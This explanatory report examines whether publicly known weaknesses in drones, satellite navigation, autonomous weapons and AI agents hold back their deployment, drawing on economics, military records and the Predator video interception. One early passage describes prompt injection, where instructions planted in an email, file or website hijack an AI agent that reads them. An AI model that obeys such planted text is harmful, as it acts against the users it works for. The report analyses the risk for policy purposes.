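# Does exploitability deter the deployment of autonomous systems?

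## What it would mean for insecurity to hold back deployment

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out at least part of its task without a person directing each step. Examples include drones, connected cars, the industrial control systems that run pumps and power grids, and AI agents, which are programs that use software tools on a person's behalf. Researchers have publicly shown that outsiders can mislead, break into or take over examples of each. This knowledge might slow the spread of such systems, since a buyer who learns that strangers can steer a product has a reason not to buy it. Whether buyers, armies and regulators act on that reason is an empirical question.

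The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warned in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that security risks, left unchecked, may "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations".

If exploitability deters deployment, insecure systems will stay rare without anyone doing more about them. If it doesn't, they will spread until something else stops them, such as a law or a disaster. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a reply to CAISI from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that without better security frameworks, adoption of agents either stalls from too much caution or "advances unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction". These outcomes call for nearly opposite policies, since a government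 would want to reassure buyers to prevent a stall and restrain sellers to prevent unchecked adoption.

### Terms

The definition above of an autonomous system is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner and a drone that flies itself to a destination its pilot picks. Debates about weapons often use a narrower definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed calling a weapon autonomous only if it can select and attack targets without human intervention, according to Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute.

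Exploitability is the property of having a weakness that an adversary could use to take over, mislead or disable a system. A front door that opens with any key of the same make is exploitable even if no burglar ever tries it. In *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats exploitability as a matter of degree, using "exploitable" for how easily an attacker can take advantage of a flaw, which depends partly on the skill needed. Vignard holds that all systems have exploitable weaknesses. If so, every deployed system is exploitable, and the useful question is whether learning of a particular weakness changes what people do.

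Hijacking means taking control of a system away from its operator, as when a stranger flies off with a hobbyist's drone. An attacker can hijack an AI agent without breaking into it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attackers who plant instructions in an email, a file or a website that the agent will read while working. An assistant told to summarise an inbox may then carry out the attacker's instructions. Such planted text is called prompt injection.

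Spoofing means feeding a system false signals that it accepts as real. For example, a spoofed phone's map might show its owner at an airport forty miles away. Jamming means drowning a signal in noise so that the system loses it, and the map then shows no position. Compromise means gaining unauthorised access to a system's software or data, with or without control of its actions. Somebody who secretly watches the feed from a home security camera has compromised it, even though the camera still works normally for its owner.

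Civilian satellite navigation can be jammed or spoofed. GPS signals are so weak when they arrive that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. They also carry no authentication or encryption, so a receiver has no built-in way to tell a fake signal from a real one. Most devices "blindly trust" whatever they receive, according to a Federal Aviation Administration briefing recorded in the FAA's *GPS Interference*. These weaknesses have long been known. In 2012, Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, called civilian GPS "the most popular unauthenticated protocol in the world" in EE Times' *Expert, lawmakers at odds over GPS security*.

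### Five responses to a known weakness

An organisation that learns of a weakness in a system it sells, uses or plans to buy has five broad options. Each leaves some trace in records of sales, flights, orders or settings, but something other than the weakness could have caused the same trace.

| Response | What the organisation does | Mark in the records | Other causes of the same mark |
|---|---|---|---|
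| Stop | Cancels the system or withdraws it from use | Cancelled orders; flights or active units fall to zero | Budget cuts, a product that failed anyway |
| Delay | Waits for a fix or for more evidence | A launch or delivery date slips, and numbers recover later | Late parts, unfinished software |
| Restriction | Deploys with less access, autonomy or range | Sales hold up while permissions, default settings or permitted routes narrow | Safety rules, privacy law |
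| Redesign | Replaces the weak component or product and carries on | Orders move to a new version or another supplier; total activity holds steady | Ordinary upgrades, trade policy |
| Tolerance | Deploys as planned with the weakness known and unrepaired | No change | Nobody in charge knew of the weakness |

Deterrence here means any stop, delay or reduction in deployment that known exploitability causes. Restricting what a system may do is harder to classify, because it can change the form of deployment without reducing the amount. For example, an AI agent that must ask its user before it pays for anything may have just as many users as one that needn't ask. Redesigning a system because of a weakness counts as deterrence only to the extent that it delays deployment or permanently drives away some users.

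Some organisations have less choice than the table suggests. CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used. For every flaw on it, US federal civilian agencies must install the vendor's update or, if the product can no longer be updated, take it off their networks. On paper, these agencies must therefore redesign or stop, and cannot tolerate the flaw. CISA only recommends the same steps to everyone else, and prefers a temporary workaround to leaving a product exposed.

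Real cases seldom fit into one row. Saltini observes in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* that nuclear-armed states hesitate to put AI into the critical functions of nuclear command and control, even as AI spreads through conventional forces. This looks like restriction, but governments have many reasons besides hacking to keep software away from nuclear launch decisions. The FAA's briefing record shows that the agency, faced with rising interference, undertook to review everything marked "GPS Required" and check that GPS is truly required. If the review produces results, flights will continue under changed procedures.

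Exploitability could even speed up deployment. Vignard predicts that if an adversary subverted an autonomous weapon and turned it on civilians or friendly forces, a military might ground the whole class while it investigated. But a footnote in the same paper records an argument that the threat of jammed communications is a reason to build more autonomous weapons, to make the arsenal more resilient. Jamming can't cut off a weapon that needs no radio link. On that argument, a weakness in remotely controlled systems speeds up the deployment of more autonomous ones, and anyone who counted only the abandoned radio links would mistake this for deterrence.

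### The missing comparison

A publicly known weakness can deter deployment even while sales rise. Suppose a company sells 80,000 drones in one year, researchers then publish a serious flaw, and the company sells 100,000 the next year. If demand was already rising and the company would have sold 130,000 without the bad news, then the news deterred 30,000 sales. In general, deterrence is D₀ − D₁, where D₁ is deployment with the weakness public and D₀ is what deployment would have been had nobody known, which can't be observed directly.

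The widespread adoption of GPS makes it hard to believe that its insecurity held back the market as a whole, but adoption figures cannot rule out that many particular projects were dropped because of it. In *GPS security a concern for university expert*, Humphreys told eeNews Europe that it "defies reason" to keep building around unauthenticated civilian signals, yet industry kept doing so. Weeden (2025) reports that billions of people now use satellite navigation every day, knowingly or not. Dyer (2026), testifying to the House of Representatives for a GPS industry group, described an "explosion" in the number of receivers and devices sold since 2017, with drone delivery and autonomous vehicles among the new users.

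Researchers have to estimate D₀ indirectly. They can look at the same product before the disclosure and assume that nothing else changed. They can look at a similar product without the flaw, but if customers switched to it out of fear, its sales will be inflated and the gap overestimated. Or they can ask people what they would have done. Hayum and colleagues suggest a comparison within a single technology. They expect barriers to agents to be lower where all inputs come from trusted people and higher where agents read web pages and messages from anybody. If security drives the decisions, adoption should lag most in the second setting. The test is sensible, but adoption could also lag there because work on the open internet may be harder for agents to do well. Hayum and colleagues also describe a popular family of open-source agents as often insecure and "yet widely adopted".

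Cancelled projects make deterrence harder to measure because they leave little public evidence. A hospital that drops a planned AI agent after a security review has no reason to announce it, whereas one that goes ahead is included in the vendor's customer count. Outsiders are left with general impressions, which conflict. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asserts that many enterprises and government agencies are delaying AI agents because the qualities that make agents useful also make them hard to control. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that many companies had adopted agents without fully understanding their flaws or planning for them. Both can be true, since "many" doesn't specify a share. The US government had no obvious way to get a figure either. CAISI asked the public whether agents were widely deployed on the open internet and how anyone could track their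 traffic there.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether insecurity holds back the deployment of weapons. An army that publishes a flaw in its own equipment helps its enemy, so outsiders may see a weapon withdrawn without learning why, or see one in service without learning whether commanders knew of a flaw. Vignard notes that checking on a rival once involved counting the physical weapons in a stockpile, and that AI and cyber capabilities are hard to count.

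A decision to hold back can also have several motives. An airline that stops flying over a war zone avoids both spoofed signals and missiles. A ministry that drops a foreign supplier may fear hidden access to the equipment, want to punish the supplier's government, or favour a domestic manufacturer, and its orders would look the same in each case. Safety and cost also influence nearly every such decision. Unless someone honestly recorded the reasons at the time, it may be impossible to tell how much of a change was due to security.

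### Demonstrated, claimed and confirmed attacks

People use the phrase "getting hacked" for three different situations. The first is a demonstrated weakness, where researchers show that an attack works under conditions they control. In 2015, for example, two researchers remotely took over a moving Jeep. Another example is the remote hijacking of a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, which Humphreys (2012) presented to Congress in *Taking It to the House*. The second is a claimed attack, where somebody says an attack happened but outsiders lack the evidence to check, as with Iran's account of how it captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011. The third is a confirmed attack, where a victim, an investigator or an agency has reliable evidence that it happened.

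Security bodies draw a similar distinction. The scale in CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, part of a standard system for rating software flaws, runs from "unreported" through "proof-of-concept" to "attacked". CISA likewise excludes research and proofs of concept from its catalogue of exploited flaws, but it counts failed attempts, including attacks on defenders' decoy computers. A flaw can therefore be listed as exploited even if no real victim lost anything.

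Few demonstrated flaws are used in attacks. CISA's *BOD 22-01* guidance cites a study of data going back to 2019 in which attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. An operator who ignores a newly published flaw may be relying on those odds. That is risky if the flaw is one that attackers do use, because they were using 42% of the exploited vulnerabilities on the day of disclosure.

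Pro-Russian hacktivists, activists who break into computers for a political cause, have a history of exaggerating what they can do, according to CISA's *Defending OT Operations Against Ongoing Pro-Russia Hacktivist Activity* (2024), and their victims reported limited disruption. US agencies and their partners later warned that such groups sometimes invent attacks, as HSToday reports in *Joint Advisory Flags Pro-Russia Hacktivist Threats to Critical Infrastructure*. Real attacks, however, can go unconfirmed for a long time. Jericho (2024) complains in *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts* that CISA's standard of proof is so strict that its catalogue lags behind mass exploitation of some flaws.

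A further difficulty with navigation signals is that jamming and accidental interference affect a receiver in the same way, so the effect does not reveal intent. *Improving the Operation and Development of Global Positioning System (GPS) Equipment Used by Critical Infrastructure* (2023), a US government guide, distinguishes the two only by intent. Even spoofing can be accidental, for instance when a device that rebroadcasts GPS indoors leaks its signal. The Government Accountability Office's *GPS Disruptions* (2022) lists solar flares alongside jamming as causes of disruption. According to the FAA briefing, an event is often over by the time anyone has verified it.

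A fabricated attack can scare off a buyer as easily as a real one, and a cancelled order is deterrence in either case. What people believed at the time explains the decision to cancel, but judging whether that decision was wise requires confirmed attacks.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show when a sensible buyer should hold back, and therefore what to look for, but it can't establish that buyers are sensible. Procurement records list dates and quantities, usually without reasons, while policy documents set out principles but no quantities. *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain* (2021), a Leiden University thesis, quotes a non-binding 2019 UN principle that lists protection against hacking and data spoofing among the concerns for states acquiring autonomous weapons. The text alone doesn't show whether any state bought differently because of it.

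War is close to a forced test of whether exploitability deters deployment, since armies face jamming daily and have to respond. But an army with no alternative may still field equipment that it would reject in peacetime. Researchers can detect small changes in behaviour from operating data, such as flight tracks and ship positions, but they have to guess the motive.

Surveys can reveal motives and abandoned plans, but they rely on what people say about themselves. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report wide agreement among those who answered CAISI that security concerns are a barrier to adopting agents. These respondents chose to write in and gave opinions, and they did not have to provide deployment figures. CAISI had also left the question about barriers off its list of questions for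 busy respondents to answer first. Experiments can supply the comparison that surveys lack by telling a random half of the participants about a weakness, though what participants say they would buy is poor evidence of what they would actually buy.

A recall proves that a manufacturer acted on a flaw, but only sales figures can show whether customers responded to it. Internet scans count exposed devices month by month, but when a device disappears from the count, its owner may have secured, scrapped or moved it. Government bans are the clearest recorded cases of deployment being stopped, but politics influences nearly all of them. AI developers sometimes publish their reasons for holding back a model or feature, which is more than most industries do. But those reasons are the developers' own account, and the public hears only about the decisions they choose to announce.

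## Theory: when a known weakness should stop a deployment and when it should not

If every system has exploitable weaknesses, as Vignard holds, no buyer can insist on perfect security. Buyers can only compare what a system will earn with what attacks on it will probably cost. In its simplest form the comparison gives a rule, which is to deploy if

B > p × L × s

Here B is the yearly benefit of the system, p is the chance of a successful attack in a given year, L is the loss from such an attack, and s is the share of that loss the deployer bears.

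Suppose a delivery company could earn $2 million a year (B) from a fleet of robots, and a hijacking of the fleet would do $30 million of damage (L). If the company pays a share s of the damage, it breaks even when the chance of attack is B / (L × s). If it pays for all the damage (s = 1), the break-even chance is 2/30, or 6.7%, and it should drop the robots if it thinks an attack is more likely than that. If it pays only a quarter (s = 0.25) and the rest falls on customers and passers-by, the break-even chance rises to 2/7.5, or 26.7%.

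Between those two figures, the company and the public want different things. At p = 15%, attacks cost $4.5 million a year on average, more than twice what the robots earn. But the company bears only about $1.1 million of that and other people bear the rest, so the company still comes out $0.9 million ahead and deploys, even though it fully understands the weakness.

The benefit also depends on what the company would do otherwise. If ordinary vans would earn $1.5 million with no risk of hijacking, the robots add only $0.5 million, so a much smaller threat is enough to rule them out.

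| The company's alternative | Break-even p if it pays for all the damage | Break-even p if it pays a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Vans that earn $1.5 million safely | 1.7% | 6.7% |

How much of the damage a company pays for can also determine whether it repairs a known flaw. Suppose the company has no vans, and that $1.2 million a year of security work would cut the chance of attack from 15% to 2%. If the company pays for all the damage, it would lose $2.5 million a year without the work and gain $0.2 million with it, so it repairs the robots and deploys them. If it pays for a quarter of the damage, it would make about $0.9 million a year without the work and $0.65 million with it, so it deploys them without fixing the flaw.

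This reasoning requires an estimate of p, and people who know a system well can disagree enormously about it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, recalls what Richard Feynman found at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If a system has a benefit of $2 million and a possible loss of $1 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 500, so the engineers would stop a deployment that the managers would continue. If the people with the lower estimates also make the decisions, a weakness that is well known inside an organisation may have no effect on what it deploys.

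### When failure is routine

When a system fails often, its operator can estimate the failure rate from experience. An army that launches a hundred drones and loses eighty to jamming has a decent estimate the same day. In such cases, the cost per success, which is the unit cost divided by the success rate, is a better measure than a yearly chance of disaster. A $500 drone that succeeds one time in five costs $2,500 per success, because the army uses five drones on average to get one hit.

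Whether $2,500 per hit is too much depends on the alternative. Suppose a missile costs $4,000 and hits nine times in ten, which works out to $4,444 per hit. The $500 drone is the better buy as long as its success rate stays above 500/4,444, or about 11%, so an 80% failure rate is not a reason to give it up in this example. At a 5% success rate, the drone would cost $10,000 per hit and the army should switch to the missile. Armies in Ukraine have had to make this calculation with real loss rates.

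The formula counts only the lost drones. A failure can do more harm than that if, say, the enemy hijacks a drone and learns where its crew is hiding. If the extra harm averages $1,000 per failure, each success, which now takes five drones and brings four failures, costs $2,500 for the drones plus $4,000 for the extra harm. At $6,500 per success, the drones cost more than the missile. Jamming and hijacking can therefore call for different decisions even if they bring down the same number of drones.

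### Arguments that weakness should deter

The philosopher Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argues that the danger of hacking is reason enough never to deploy autonomous weapons. He starts with an argument in their favour, that robots might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers because they don't suffer from battle fatigue or decide to ignore the chain of command. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed fitting military robots with an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the laws of war.

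Klincewicz replies that such software would have to pick out the few facts that matter from the countless facts about a scene. Philosophers call this the frame problem. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a robot that must fetch a battery from a room that also contains a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, overlooking that the bomb is on the wagon too. Engineers then build a robot that considers every consequence of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working out that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

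The rest of the argument is that software able to solve the frame problem would be enormously complex, and so would have more bugs for attackers to exploit. On this view, a hijacked weapon could do so much harm that the risk outweighs any gain in lawful behaviour.

Klincewicz cites research going back to 1990 for the link between complexity and bugs, and few programmers would dispute it. His description of the software is more dated. He imagined a great many search programs, one for each kind of situation, and says in a note that he does not explicitly consider solutions based on machine learning. A system that learns from examples gets much of its behaviour from its training data, so coding errors account for less of what can go wrong. This probably doesn't make the weapon any safer, because such a system would be exploitable even if its code had no errors. Vignard describes how slightly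 altering a stop sign could lead a neural network to classify it as a speed limit sign, though a person might see nothing odd.

To hijack a weapon through a bug, an attacker also needs access to it. Klincewicz grants that a weapon with no link to the outside world would be difficult or impossible to hijack. He objects that it would suit only predictable battlefields, such as open desert or sea, and that it would make moral responsibility harder to assign. Scharre doubts that isolation protects a weapon that well, because malware can still get in during maintenance. He calls it "a strange choice" to make a weapon fully autonomous out of fear of hackers, since nobody could then recall it if something went wrong. If cutting the link reduced the yearly chance of hijacking from 5% to 1% but raised the loss from a hijacking from $10 million to $100 million, the expected yearly loss would double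 from $0.5 million to $1 million. With other numbers it could fall, so Scharre's objection depends on how much a recall link limits the damage.

The last step of Klincewicz's argument is the weakest. He admits in a note that he assumes hacked weapons would do significantly more harm than soldiers who break the laws of war, and that this claim needs a more rigorous defence than he gives it. He also argues that no computer is safe from a determined attacker. That puts p above zero, but the decision rule stops a deployment only if p is above the break-even value.

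Klincewicz's argument undermines only one moral reason for deploying autonomous weapons. It leaves other reasons intact, such as their speed or resistance to jamming. He accepts that governments may take the risk of exploitation in order to deploy before their rivals. He replies that they can't reduce that risk by much, but this doesn't settle whether they would be wrong to accept it.

Scharre pays more attention to the size of the loss, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the system can keep failing before a person steps in. An operator who must approve each shot has a chance to halt the weapon after one mistake, but a fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Weapons of the same type also share their flaws, so an enemy who found a flaw might turn a whole fleet against its owners.

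The decision rule considers only average losses, so it understates the risk when many weapons share a flaw. Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons, each with a 1% chance of being hijacked in a year. If the hijackings are independent, the army should expect to lose about ten weapons a year, and losing all 1,000 is practically impossible. If a single flaw opens every weapon at once, the army has a 1% chance each year of losing all 1,000 and otherwise loses none. The average is ten a year in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer. But an army that can absorb ten losses every year may not survive losing 1,000 weapons in one day, so it should require a much lower p when the weapons share a flaw.

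A small probability of failure can also mislead when a weapon is used many times. Scharre supposes that officials would reject a weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting its own side but might accept one with a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the second weapon meets friendly forces a million times in a campaign, it would still hit them about a hundred times. His real example is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those were 2 of only 11 engagements, but they were also a tiny fraction of the occasions on which a Patriot could have hit a friendly aircraft, since the coalition had deployed 60 batteries and flew 41,000 sorties. These were accidents, though, and accident rates are a poor guide to attacks, because an enemy who knows of a flaw can wait for the worst possible moment to use it.

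Scharre asks for less than Klincewicz does. He wants militaries to keep a person approving targets wherever they can, and to accept full autonomy only if the military need is very great. He would therefore restrict deployment first and stop it only as a fallback. He also concedes that weaker states, or states fighting for survival, may "quite logically" take bigger risks. For them, B is so large that almost no value of p would rule a weapon out.

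Vignard adds that operators who have lost contact with an autonomous weapon can't tell whether an enemy has tampered with it. A weapon that loiters for weeks also gives the enemy more time to find a flaw, and its owners may have no way to install a fix. Machine learning systems sometimes solve problems in ways that surprise their designers, and operators who have grown used to odd behaviour lose one sign of an attack.

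Each of these would increase either the chance of a successful attack or the damage done before anybody noticed. All are plausible, but none is quantified, so they don't establish that any particular weapon is past break-even. In Vignard's own scenario, a military grounds a whole class of weapons after one has already attacked the wrong people. Deployment stops there because of a disaster, and the military could have tolerated the weakness for years beforehand.

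### Arguments that it won't

Economists who study computer security have mostly tried to explain why insecure products sell so well. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them are not the ones harmed by the failure. Their best-known example is card fraud. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally refuse refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure, so any customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think their staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

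The example covers only two countries, and their banks differed in other ways. It also concerns how well banks secured their cash machines rather than whether to deploy them, since banks in both countries kept the machines running. Even the American rule, under which the deployer paid, led to better security rather than fewer machines.

The harm can also fall on strangers. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to air pollution, because people who connect them to the internet don't bear the full consequences. They cite the economist Hal Varian, who observed that a sensible consumer might spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping their hard disk, but might not spend it to stop their computer from joining an attack on Microsoft's website. The owner of a hijackable robot lawnmower is in the same position if the likely victim lives next door. In the decision rule, s is then close to zero,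 so almost no weakness would deter the owner.

Competition for users gives sellers another reason to deploy despite a known weakness. In many software markets, the first company to attract many users keeps them because other companies build products that work with its own. A company that takes time to work on security can lose that lead. Anderson and Moore call the attitude "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such markets. They add that companies building a dominant position commonly ignore security at first and tighten it later, partly to lock customers in. If they are right, known weaknesses should be most common in young, fast-growing markets, where disclosing them could deter the most deployment.

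Buyers could punish this behaviour if they could recognise a secure product. Anderson and Moore argue that most can't, and borrow an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car would sell at that price. The good cars leave the market and the price drops towards $1,000. A software company that spends money on security has the same problem, because customers have no reason to believe its product is more secure and won't pay extra for it.

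This argument is weaker for famous flaws than for hidden ones, because a public demonstration of an attack gives buyers some of the missing information. But they learn about only one product. Rival products may be just as bad and not have attracted a researcher yet, and a buyer who suspects this has little reason to switch. Disclosure does put pressure on sellers. Anderson and Moore cite work by Arora and colleagues, who found that public disclosure led vendors to fix flaws faster, and that attacks increased while the number of reported flaws fell over time. This suggests that sellers usually respond to bad publicity by redesigning the product.

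### Why most weaknesses go unused

All of these arguments assume that attacks do come. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why most internet users get through each year apparently unharmed despite poor security. They argue that someone who attacks millions of people at once has to make a profit on average, and so will not always exploit the weakest point in a defence, as is usually assumed. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

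A mass attack is profitable if the share of targets that yield something, multiplied by the gain from each of those, exceeds the cost per target. If one target in 500 yields $1,000, the attack brings in an average of $2 per target. At a cost of $5 per target, the attacker loses money, even though many targets may be worth robbing individually. If software lowers the cost to $1, the same attack becomes profitable even though defences are no weaker. Operators who ignore a flaw because nobody has used it yet are assuming that attacks will stay expensive.

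The argument is also limited to attackers who want money and can't tell in advance who is worth attacking. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks that take about the same effort however many people they reach from attacks that take additional effort for each victim. The second kind is worthwhile only when a few victims hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are. A power station is such a victim, and so is an AI agent that everyone knows can move a company's money, but most owners of robot vacuum cleaners are not. The argument is therefore strongest for cheap consumer devices and nearly worthless for weapons, since an enemy army doesn't need to profit from its attacks.

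Recent counts support the claim that attackers leave most flaws alone. The security company VulnCheck (2026) found that by the end of 2025, attackers had used 1% of the software flaws published that year. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives the total as 422 out of more than 40,000. VulnCheck tracked published attack code for far more of the year's flaws, over 10,000, though much of the AI-written code didn't work.

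VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which the first evidence of real attacks appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Some of the 495 were published in earlier years, so the percentage is not the share of new flaws that attackers used. It fell because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number exploited. VulnCheck added 884 exploited flaws to its list in 2025, an average of 442 per half-year, so the 2026 count is about 12% higher. Attackers used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI tools, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall figure.

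The 1.4% figure is the wrong value for p in the decision rule, because a product can have many flaws and an attacker needs only one. If a product had 50 known flaws, each with an independent 1.4% chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one would be about 50%. Real flaws aren't independent, because attackers concentrate on popular products, so some deployers face much worse odds than this and many face better. An exploited flaw can also affect anywhere from one victim to a hundred thousand. CIO Dive reported that attackers were exploiting the few flaws they did use faster, and on a larger scale, than ever before. AI products are among the newer targets, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists agents and model-building tools among those with known exploitation.

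### When the useful feature is also the weakness

Schneider argues that armed forces often cannot escape the problem by choosing a system with the same abilities and fewer weaknesses. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, she describes a "capability/vulnerability paradox", in which the networks that make a modern military effective also give its enemies something to attack. She sorts militaries by capability and vulnerability, and marks the combination of high capability and low vulnerability as not possible with current technology.

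One of her examples is a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. The old analogue version needs a well-trained crew and can take only a few instructions from headquarters, but it has no network that an attacker could use to reach it. The digital version tracks more targets, is easier to operate and counters jamming automatically, but it depends on software and network links that an enemy could attack. For the SA-3, one such missile system, the advertised chance of destroying a target is 0.5 with the analogue equipment and between 0.72 and 0.99 with the digital upgrade.

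Those figures allow a rough test of whether the weakness should stop the upgrade. If an attack disabled the digital system in a fraction q of engagements, the system's chance of success would be 0.72 × (1 − q), using the lowest advertised figure. That stays above 0.5 as long as q is below about 31%, or about 49% using the highest figure. An air force could expect hackers to defeat the new radar in a quarter of engagements and still be right to buy it.

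The calculation relies on advertised figures, which overstate performance, and treats each engagement as separate. An enemy would more likely save the attack for one important night and disable every radar at once. Later reports suggested that Israel had disabled Syrian air defences in something like this way before an air raid in 2007, though Schneider says only that a cyberattack was perhaps the cause. A defender who fears such an attack has good reason to keep some analogue equipment. Schneider recommends manual backups and training without networks, but admits that these are expensive and take time away from practice with the better equipment.

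Few militaries have stayed out of hackers' reach by declining to digitise. Schneider cites Cuba and Zimbabwe as examples of states that still have largely analogue forces, and says such states have generally lacked the money or the need to modernise. This is her judgement, and she doesn't support it with records of their decisions. If she is right, exploitability isn't what kept these states from digitising, even though their forces look the most deterred by it.

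### Four predictions

The two sets of arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Klincewicz and Scharre mostly discuss what a responsible military should do, while the economists explain what people do when others bear the losses. Applied to the decision rule, the arguments suggest four conditions under which known exploitability is more likely to hold back deployment.

Routine failures should deter deployment more than rare disasters, because frequent losses appear in the deployer's own accounts, whereas the risk of a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe is an estimate that managers can argue is too high. This prediction would be wrong if buyers abandoned products after a laboratory demonstrated a weakness that had never affected a customer, while armies kept flying drones that cost more per hit than the alternative.

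Deployers should be less willing to deploy a system with a known weakness if they pay for the damage themselves. The cleanest test compares the same technology under two liability rules, as with the American and British banks. Deployers who pay may try to repair a system before cancelling it, so the effect could show up as recalls and redesigns while sales hold steady.

When a good substitute exists, deterrence should be more common and should take the form of buyers switching to a rival product or an older method. When there is no substitute, users are likely to tolerate weaknesses that outsiders would find unacceptable. If total activity fell even though no alternative was available, that would be strong evidence that fear of attack can outweigh a large benefit.

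Finally, deployment should stop more often where a gatekeeper, such as a regulator, security reviewer or minister, can refuse it on behalf of others. Gatekeepers often get little credit for a system that works and a lot of blame for one that fails. If an official in the delivery robot example feels 5% of the $2 million benefit and 50% of the $30 million loss, the official's break-even chance of attack is 0.1/15, or about 0.7%. That is a tenth of what it would be for a company that paid for all the damage. Insurers could have the same effect by charging more for risky systems. Anderson and Moore found the market for such insurance underdeveloped in 2006, partly because insurers dislike attacks that hit many customers at once.

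These conditions can favour opposite decisions. An army flying drones under heavy jamming sees them fail routinely and bears the losses itself, which should encourage it to stop, but it may have no substitute and nobody with the authority to refuse deployment. If it keeps flying them, the lack of an alternative outweighed the losses. A city considering driverless taxis is in nearly the reverse position, with few attacks so far, plenty of ordinary taxis, and a licensing office that can refuse permission.

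## Military records: intercepted video, the lost RQ-170 and weapons that failed security tests

The American Predator drone is an early test of these predictions, because the US military knew about one of its weaknesses for over a decade before it caught an enemy using it. Pilots flew the Predator remotely. It could carry missiles, but much of its value lay in its live video, which it sent to troops on the ground without encryption.

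### The Predator's open video

In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been watching Predator video with $25.95 software. HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* reports that officials also knew of at least one case in Afghanistan, but had no evidence that anyone had jammed the drones or taken control of them. The security expert Schneier points out in *Intercepting Predator Video* that the military had always encrypted the separate channel that carries the pilots' commands. The militants therefore hadn't hijacked the drones, but they could see which buildings and roads the Americans were watching, and perhaps leave before an attack.

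The Pentagon had plenty of warning, going back to the 1990s, that its drones could be hacked (CBS News, *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking*; De Luce, 2009, *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | A senior Pentagon official says that sharing Predator video by commercial satellite makes it available to anybody in the beam | CBS News |
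| 1999 | An Air Force officer's presentation notes that the Predator's data links are unencrypted by design | CBS News |
| 2002 | A British satellite hobbyist comes across NATO surveillance video from the Kosovo war | CBS News |
| 2004–05 | Members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discuss the missing encryption, and senior staff dismiss the concern | De Luce |
| 2005 | A report for the CIA's director finds it likely that Iraq had picked up US drone video before the 2003 invasion | CBS News |
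| December 2008 | US forces capture a militant whose laptop holds drone video | HeraldNet |
| July 2009 | US forces find more drone video on other militants' laptops | HeraldNet |

Weight was one reason the Air Force left the video unencrypted. The first Predators were 27 feet long, had an 85-horsepower engine and could lift only half a ton of fuel, cameras and radios. The Air Force deliberately left off the heavy encryption equipment, according to a Wired report that Jonjic-Beitter quotes. The computer scientist Bellovin (2009) adds in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* that video encryption equipment was uncommon in 1995 and would probably have raised the price of the aircraft. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan also wanted drones urgently. *UAV video remains free to download* (2012) reports that Air Force leaders later described the open video as a risk they had to take to deliver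 the drones quickly.

The hardest problem may have been managing the keys, the secret codes that a receiver needs to unscramble encrypted video. Someone has to produce them, deliver them to every unit, protect them from capture and replace them. The people watching Predator video included soldiers of several nationalities, with different security clearances and equipment, and they kept moving. If a key failed to arrive, a patrol would have no aerial video. Schneier thought this was a greater danger than eavesdropping, since militants who intercepted random video streams would seldom know what they were looking at. He called leaving the video unencrypted "almost certainly the right decision", though he told readers below the article that he lacked the information for a complete analysis.

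To illustrate his argument, suppose that key failures would blank the screen on 20 missions in every 1,000, and that eavesdropping spoils 5. Encryption would then do four times as much harm as good. If cheap software spreads and eavesdropping spoils 40 missions, encryption becomes the better choice, even though the drone hasn't changed. Bellovin also makes this point about how threats change over time. The United States saw no major enemy in 1995, and by the time that had changed, it owned many ground stations built to receive unencrypted video.

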